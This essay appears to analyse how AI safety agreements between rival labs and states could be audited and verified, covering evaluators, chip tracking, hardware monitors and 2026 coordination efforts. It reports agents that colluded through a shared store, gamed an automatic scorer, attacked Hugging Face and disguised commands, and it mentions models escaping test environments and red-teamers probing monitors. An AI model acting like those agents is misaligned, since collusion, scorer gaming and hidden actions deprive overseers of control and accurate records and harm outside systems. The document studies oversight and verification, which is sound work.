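The weakness of the lowest level matters a great deal between rivals. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its argument that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Such a review may be good enough for a customer who thinks the company is honest but careless, but it is little help to a competitor who suspects it of cheating.

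AAL-2 could probably support an agreement to run named tests before each release, because a company that skipped the tests would have to forge records and count on its staff to lie in interviews. Existing audits are least able to verify the agreement Amodei most wants, a limit on the pace of development. The most likely violation is a training run that the company never mentions, and only AAL-4 is meant to rule out deception on that scale.

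### Rivals and governments test models together

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a simple form of joint audit in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models behaved about as well as its own or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far fewer but made more errors. Which company seems more careful depends on whether the reader considers refusals or errors worse.

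A competitor has a strong incentive to look for faults, so its praise is more credible than a hired consultant's. But the exercise gave neither company much evidence about what the other might be hiding. Any paying customer could have tested the same models, and neither company saw the other's unreleased models or training. Each also chose its own tests, and the two reports were not meant to rank the companies precisely. The exercise did show that rivals could work together on testing.

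Governments have also tested models jointly. The American and British AI safety institutes tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. An international network of such institutes has run several joint exercises, the first on Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. A 2025 exercise on AI agents focused on testing methods rather than the models' performance, because institutes need to agree on a method before they can compare results. China doesn't belong to the network, so these exercises build shared methods among countries that already trust one another fairly well.

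METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that is the closest thing so far to a single auditor for the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that METR could assess the risk from misbehaving AI agents inside the companies. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Because one group examined all four companies over the same month, each could compare itself with the others on roughly equal terms. But the companies took part voluntarily, and they were not yet bound by any agreement whose violation METR could have detected.

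### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders look into the attack while its own investigation was still going on. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

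About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They organized projects to fool the automatic scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran. This makes auditing harder, because a company could honestly hand over records that its own AI has falsified.

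The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about its data and pointed out gaps, and they spent six days there in all. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would have got that wrong, and probably other things too.

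OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent another attack. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but METR had not seen it and did not check its claims. A rival who read both reports would learn a lot about what went wrong but very little about whether OpenAI had fixed it.

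METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. More importantly, it admits in a footnote that the investigators worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but even an unpaid auditor could lose future access by criticizing the companies it relies on for invitations.

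### Evaluators who stay

An embedded evaluator stays at the company instead of leaving after six days. Amodei called this continuing access the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable, and OpenAI has said that it intends to follow Anthropic's example. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. It is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

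Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies. The company plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

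At OpenAI the work has been more occasional. METR's *Updates* list a three-week exercise in October in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents for misbehavior and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result. Each company therefore knows that the other has let the same outsiders look for holes in its monitoring, which gives both a little assurance.

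Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law expert and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, has criticized Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. She points out that bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases can close it, while embedded evaluators can only investigate and report. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, she thinks that evaluators whom the company selects, restricts and ignores would look much like an internal compliance department. She concedes that bank examiners have missed major failures and often grew too close to the banks.

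In an agreement between rivals, evaluators' lack of power matters less than she suggests, provided the other parties hear about a violation in time. In the earlier monitoring example, a developer with L = 10 stayed in the agreement because its rival would respond to cheating, and nobody needed the authority to shut it down. But an evaluator who spends months negotiating what to publish can't warn the other parties in time. The terms should let evaluators report a suspected breach of the agreement immediately, even if the full evidence comes later.

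### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

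METR's record with Anthropic is better than this would suggest. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR disagreed with the company again in November. Its independence has had limits, however. METR (2026) received no payment for a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

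Commercial auditors may face stronger pressure. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private auditors. Connecticut has passed a law letting the state approve up to five such organizations in a pilot, while a similar California bill failed. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under these plans developers would typically choose and pay the auditors that certify them.

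Even a modest bias could make an audit useless. In the first audit example, a clean report from an auditor who catches half of racing companies persuaded A to comply. If that auditor keeps quiet about half of the violations it finds, to avoid losing the client, the report raises A's estimate from 0.4 to only 0.47, and A races. A also races if the auditor is honest but A suspects this bias.

The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to pick and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things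 at once, so it can't show that random assignment alone would have worked. It also had hundreds of factories and many people who could measure smoke, whereas AI has a handful of frontier developers and few people who know how to audit them.

AI Frontiers favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the danger. This should work for accidents that insurers can pay for. It works less well for a catastrophe, because an insurer with $10 billion loses no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $10 billion one. An insurer also has no particular reason to care whether its client is breaking a pact with rivals, unless the breach makes a claim more likely.

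A public authority could appoint the auditors or supervise them. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. They would also limit how quickly people can move between auditors and AI companies. In Europe, the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, without an invitation from the company. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for such models took effect in August 2026.

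None of this increases the number of auditors. Teams of six at six companies would need 36 people with rare skills, most of whom could earn more by working for the companies. Money may not be the main constraint, at least for METR, which secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Using AI to do more of the work would help, but the investigators at OpenAI found that it often makes mistakes.

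### Getting the result to every rival

An auditor's report creates common knowledge of compliance only if all the parties understand what the auditor checked, receive the result together and trust the auditor. Current practice does not fully meet any of these conditions.

Auditors have no settled standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who was also an investigator at OpenAI, would rather have outsiders produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. She argues that this creates common knowledge between companies, which find it socially and legally hard to share details privately. She mostly means knowledge of which safety methods work. An agreement would still need a rule precise enough for an auditor to tell whether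 a company had broken it.

Trade secrets also limit what outside evaluators can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out anything that could speed up other AI developers, but an agreement on pace would have to reassure those same developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence they covered, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

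Anthropic's reason is fair because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors speed up theirs. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by meeting with all the companies together and telling them only whether each stayed within the agreed limit.

A shared auditor is also an attractive target for thieves because it holds every company's secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR 2026). It still had two security incidents this year (METR 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. State hackers would presumably try harder if METR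 held the secrets of every frontier developer.

Rivals who can't agree on one auditor could each nominate one and require both to sign. If each auditor catches half of racing companies and their mistakes are independent, together they miss a quarter, so a clean report from both raises A's estimate of the probability that the company is complying from 0.4 to 0.73. If both auditors depend on the same company records, they are likely to miss the same things, and the second signature adds little evidence.

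Competition law limits what companies can agree among themselves. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete at cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the carmakers' cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck of the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. By analogy, agreeing on a common set of safety tests should carry fairly little legal risk for AI companies. A joint limit on how fast they improve their models looks more like the agreement that was fined, even though it would be meant to reduce harm.

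An independent auditor helps with part of this problem, because the companies don't have to show each other their plans. But using an auditor doesn't make an unlawful limit lawful, and an auditor who passed sensitive commercial details between competitors could create a new offense. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would be legally safer for them than a private pact, and would also bind companies that had refused to sign one.

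### One set of findings, different limits

Parties that disagree about acceptable risk can still use the same audit if the auditor reports measurements instead of a verdict on whether a model is "safe". Suppose an auditor repeatedly tries to get past a safeguard against helping with biological weapons. One company will release a model only if fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed, and another accepts anything below 5%. Each can apply its own limit to the success rate the auditor reports. If both published their limits beforehand, each can also predict what the other will do.

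The stricter company needs a larger audit. If no attempt succeeds, about 60 attempts are enough to show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, but showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. The parties should therefore run enough attempts to test the strictest limit, since everyone else can use those results too. If they run only 60 to save money, the stricter company will learn too little to act on and may suspect that the others intended this.

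Limits that can't be expressed as numbers cause more trouble. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thinks those models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the company's report and much other confidential data, so lack of access doesn't explain the difference. Much of the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it.

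In a pact between rivals, a disagreement like this could decide whether a company had to stop work. Each company would be tempted to read the evidence leniently for itself and strictly for its competitors. The pact would have to specify who bears the burden of proof and who decides when the auditor and the company disagree.

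## Engineering studies of checks between states

Rival companies can take a dispute over an audit to a regulator or a court, but the United States and China have no authority above them. Each would also expect the other to use inspections for spying. Engineers are looking for checks whose results both governments could trust. The checks available soonest, such as sending inspectors into data centers, expose the most secrets. Checks that would expose less still need months or years of work.

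### Three reports on what states could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) covers topics ranging from sharing research to regulating weapons.

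| | Rules considered | Main assumptions | Usable now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Where AI chips are; whether known chips are doing a large training run; whether safety tests used the real model | Strong political will; cheating by well-equipped states | Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Most other methods, which need years |
| Baker and colleagues | Any rule about the models, data or code in large-scale AI work | States determined to hide violations; a need to protect secrets | Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence, with a little preparation | Checks built into chips or attached to them |
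| Harack and colleagues | Sharing knowledge, sharing chips, pooling resources, preparing for emergencies, regulating AI | Developers can train large models across many small sites; capability per chip may rise fast; treaties may cover secret military work | Pooling resources; sharing, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Rules on computing in data centers, within about five years; AI weapons stay hard to check |

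The reports broadly agree, but they are not independent. Miles Brundage worked on two of them, and Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues. The reports also rest mainly on earlier literature and expert judgment, because hardly anyone had built the devices they describe.

None of these studies settles which rules would make AI safe. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a state can prove a model scored below a limit on a test, someone still has to show that the limit is right.

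### Counting chips

An agreement would probably begin as New START did, with declarations. Each state would list its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would then visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

It is much harder to confirm that there are no other chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because few companies can make the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them.

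Inspectors at these factories could count new chips, but customers already own millions. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalog of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the chips. Satellites can reliably find a data center that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but a smaller one may look like any other building.

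Satellites could miss sites with several thousand chips, a scale that already concerns Baker and colleagues. If Harack and colleagues are right that developers will be able to train a large model across many small sites, even smaller sites will matter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared sites will be the first check to fail as dangerous AI needs fewer chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

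Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are used for. They could ask the operator to declare every job. They would then rerun a random sample, compare the results and add up the time that the verified jobs took. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of this time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for. If a forbidden training run would take a million chip-hours, the operator can't have done one there that month.

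Re-running a job requires the company's model and data, the secrets it most wants to protect. Limiting what the chips can do would avoid this. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data that groups need to exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would have to check the wiring but would never see any code.

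A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG, would put a second processor next to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. This processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report any mismatch. It could also enforce rules, such as by blocking connections to unapproved chips. A government might accept the reporting version more readily, because a device that can stop its chips could give a rival a way to switch them off.

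In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists flexHEGs among the technologies that need research, but classes physical inspection as ready to use.

Some methods depend on people instead. Inspectors can interview staff separately and compare their answers, and a treaty can protect employees who report violations. If each of 100 people working on a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With ten people, it would be 18%. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to work well. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal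 they are. The staff of a national security project may be few, loyal and afraid of the same punishment.

### Why a shared device does more than a spy

Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six ways of checking compliance. A state can gather intelligence without the other state's permission, but the knowledge it gains is private, which makes it much less useful for keeping an agreement.

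Suppose China is complying, and American spies establish this with 95% confidence. If both countries have the payoffs of the two developers with L = 20, the United States has enough assurance to comply. But China doesn't know what the spies found. If China thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States has been reassured, and expects it to race otherwise, then China puts the probability of American compliance at only 0.3, below its own threshold of 1/2. China therefore has reason to start racing, which would make the spies' report out of date.

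The United States could show China its evidence, but this might expose its sources. Aumann's argument about promises implies that China would learn nothing from an assurance without the evidence.

Now suppose engineers from both countries have examined a monitoring device in the Chinese data center, and it sends the same report to both governments at once. If each government is 95% confident in the report, and both know this about each other, it is common 0.95-belief that China is complying. With a similar device in American data centers, both countries have enough assurance. Harack and colleagues label the results of the checks "common knowledge" in their diagram of such a system.

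This works only if both sides have equally good reason to trust the device. If one side secretly knew of a flaw, the other would wrongly believe that they both trusted it. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from rival countries design the device together and justify every choice to one another.

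If the countries can't work together that closely, each could build its own processor to the same specification. The device would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed, so each country would need to trust only its own. Both countries would still need to trust the enclosure around the processors, which might require one enclosure inside another.

Factories could also introduce flaws, so Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors test one in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there are 1,000, and a 95% chance if there are 3,000. They would almost certainly miss a single compromised device. Missing one may not matter for a limit on large training runs, which need many chips, but one could be enough for someone to leak a powerful model.

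Even a perfect device reports only on the chips attached to it. Each state would still rely largely on its own satellites and spies to look for undeclared chips, and might keep its suspicions to itself. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include challenge inspections, which let one state demand a visit to a suspicious site. After the visit, both governments would know what the inspectors had found.

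### Confirming a rule without learning the secrets

The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory answered one question and revealed little else. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), proposes a system that would do the same for AI work, roughly as follows:

1. Devices on the data center's network cables turn the data passing through them into fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes, but that doesn't allow anyone to reconstruct the data.
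2. The other state receives only the fingerprints, while the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the other state picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data into a secure, isolated computing facility. If the operator has altered the data, the fingerprints won't match.
4. Computers in the facility re-run the work and release only an agreed answer, such as whether the operator used an approved model.

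*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for the first two steps. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends out, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints leave the building. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks will find at least one false record 96% of the time, however many records there are. If only one record in a million is false, reaching similar confidence would take about three million checks.

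The device wouldn't prevent a secret computation, but it would make the results difficult to get out. It depends on guards and cameras to ensure that the data center has no other connections. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built it yet, but they estimate that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Harack and colleagues also consider a quicker approach that uses confidential computing, a security feature already in some leading AI chips. It lets two parties run a program that both have approved on one party's private data, so that both see only the result. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could withstand an attack by a well-equipped state. Cankaya's system does not rely on any chip that both sides must trust, but it needs more new equipment.

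Both approaches need a facility where neither side can steal the other's data, and nobody has built one that rival powers would trust. Re-running AI work also doesn't always produce exactly the same output, even with the same model, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept.

They must also decide how to interpret a mismatch, since a software bug or a random hardware error could look like cheating. Cankaya recommends that governments agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations that continue until the cause is clear.

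### The tests of 2026

Engineers have begun to test parts of these systems. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during permitted work. A monitor trained only on these recordings flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained forbidden training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 training episodes hidden within permitted work, typically after three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

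At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors might be able to ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off many at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip and a very small model. The monitor can also miss training, with no sign that anything is wrong, if the recording of the permitted work is incomplete or falsified.

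A power meter is much less useful for showing how much work a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors couldn't use total power to rule out hidden work greater than the chip's rated capacity for the declared kind of work. Letting inspectors re-run the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced this to about 6%. Across 100,000 chips, 6% is equivalent to 6,000 chips, enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale AI work.

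*Memory Wipes*, samdorey's study for the engineering firm Amodo Design, tested a way to prove that a computer's memory holds no hidden data. The computer fills its memory with specified numbers, and the inspector asks for some of them at random. The computer can answer in time only if it has stored the numbers, which leaves almost no room for anything else. For one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, the process would take an estimated 43 minutes without the disks and about a day with them. Few operators would want to stop such expensive machines for a day very often.

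A harder test is under way in Europe, where the company Lucid is installing a complete verification system on 16 H100 chips in two servers at a government-funded research institute. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the institute will try to defeat the system while the chips do their normal work. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the results of the 18-month project will be public even if the system fails. Lucid says the system will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack", and that nobody knows how to extend it to 100,000 chips.

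The cost of a full system is also unknown. Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data center with $10 billion of hardware, that would be under $1 billion, and ideally under $100 million.

Recruiting skilled inspectors may be harder than funding them. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, reports that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to keep revising their methods, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons.

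The shortage is worst in China, whose engineers would have to examine any shared device before both governments could rely on it. After a 2026 workshop, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that mainland China had essentially no research community working on how to verify an AI treaty.

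## The attempt to slow frontier AI together in 2026

AI companies were trying to reach an agreement while engineers tested ways to check compliance with one. By December 2026, it was common knowledge that many people at the leading American companies worried about the pace of AI, and that six companies had promised certain safety controls. The companies still had no common limit on pace, so nobody could check whether a company was keeping to one.

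### Anthropic makes its restraint conditional

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

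The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stricter safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic aims to follow the stricter safeguards only when it can be "confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet.

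A company in an assurance game would write much the same policy as Anthropic's. Rivals can learn from the policy that Anthropic might hold back if they do. But if two companies both adopted it, each could wait indefinitely for the other to go first. Both would keep their word if they held back, since each would have grounds for confidence, but they would also keep it if they raced, since neither would have such grounds.

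Anthropic also concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. A company that sincerely wanted to reciprocate might therefore not know whether a rival was "doing the same". Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers have to make a case for safety, and whether each case is good enough.

The earlier promise would have reassured a nervous rival more, if the rival believed it. But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic had just done. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8. It publishes each version with the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026), so competitors can see exactly what it has stopped promising, though they can't count on the current version lasting.

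Weak evidence was another reason for the change. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it explained that it had hoped a model reaching a danger threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies ended. Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

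A single company may also be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is currently impossible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until Anthropic had such security could have meant pausing for as long as the government declined to help.

### From a shared worry to a signed promise

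The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Amodei. Anyone at one of these companies could see that senior people at its competitors had signed too, which made their concern common knowledge, as Schulman had hoped. The signers asked the government for tools to slow AI development, but didn't promise to slow it themselves.

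The statement also publicized a more discouraging belief, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In an assurance game, this belief can be self-fulfilling. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

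By September, Amodei wanted to slow down because AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger because researchers can now learn from models that really do deceive and cheat. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to study for such behavior.

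His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company, limits that companies in democracies would set together, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. Within hours, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the head of Google DeepMind endorsed slower development. This showed everyone that the rivals at least wanted to be seen to favor it, but nobody had written the agreement that a joint limit required.

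The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 produced a signed promise, though on a different subject. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of protection:

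1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, and keep it from breaking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The signatories sat around one table with President Trump, who published their signatures, so their promise became common knowledge more fully than most do. But it covered controls rather than the pace of development, so Zuckerberg could sign it while opposing a coordinated slowdown. It also carries no legal penalty, so a company that meant to neglect its controls had little reason not to sign.

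Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. There is a reasonable case for this. The companies know their systems better than any regulator and can change their controls faster than Congress can change a law. Three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents in which their models got out of test environments. A stricter text might also have driven away a signatory, and one company racing ahead can be enough to make the others race.

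The main difficulty is that a company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so its own interest may lead it to take more risk than others would accept. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. An internal team and a board committee can help only if executives and directors act on what they hear.

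Even people who welcomed the accord disagreed about what should come next. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as finished. The text mentions that later laws or regulations may make sense, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could eventually produce more precise rules for auditors to check.

### What the signatories did next

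Anthropic soon let METR embed evaluators at the company. It also planned to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier as a whole. Unlike the accord, a law could penalize violations and bind companies that would rather race.

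On November 30, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop stronger safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January.

Competitors can easily check this kind of restraint, because nobody can sell a model to the public in secret. So the delay is one of the few cases in 2026 where a company's conduct, and not just its promise, became common knowledge. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one, which was the first danger Amodei described in September. A rival that sees no new product from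 Anthropic therefore can't infer that its research has slowed.

The delay is also hard to interpret as a costly signal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. If investors reward a delay, a company that cares little about safety might announce one too. The delay still costs Anthropic six weeks of sales while competitors remain free to release their own models. But Nolan also notes that the company was facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, so an observer could attribute the delay to concern for its reputation as easily as to caution.

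OpenAI has been less specific about pace. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may spare the company some pressure from shareholders, but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. OpenAI later let outsiders attack its system for monitoring its own agents. The signatories have until December 31 to hire their safety auditors, so it is too early to judge how well they have kept that promise.

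### Whether a company should stop first

In the autumn, writers on AI safety argued over what a worried company should do in the meantime. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, named one answer SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under his definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Worried employees should quit, even if they work on safety, and a worried country should restrict AI even if other countries won't.

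Alexander opposes this. His first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his reply to critics, where he argues that if both fail, the better side isn't obliged to surrender. He considers war evil, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. He would like all countries to give up nuclear weapons together, but doesn't think one country should do so while its enemies keep theirs.

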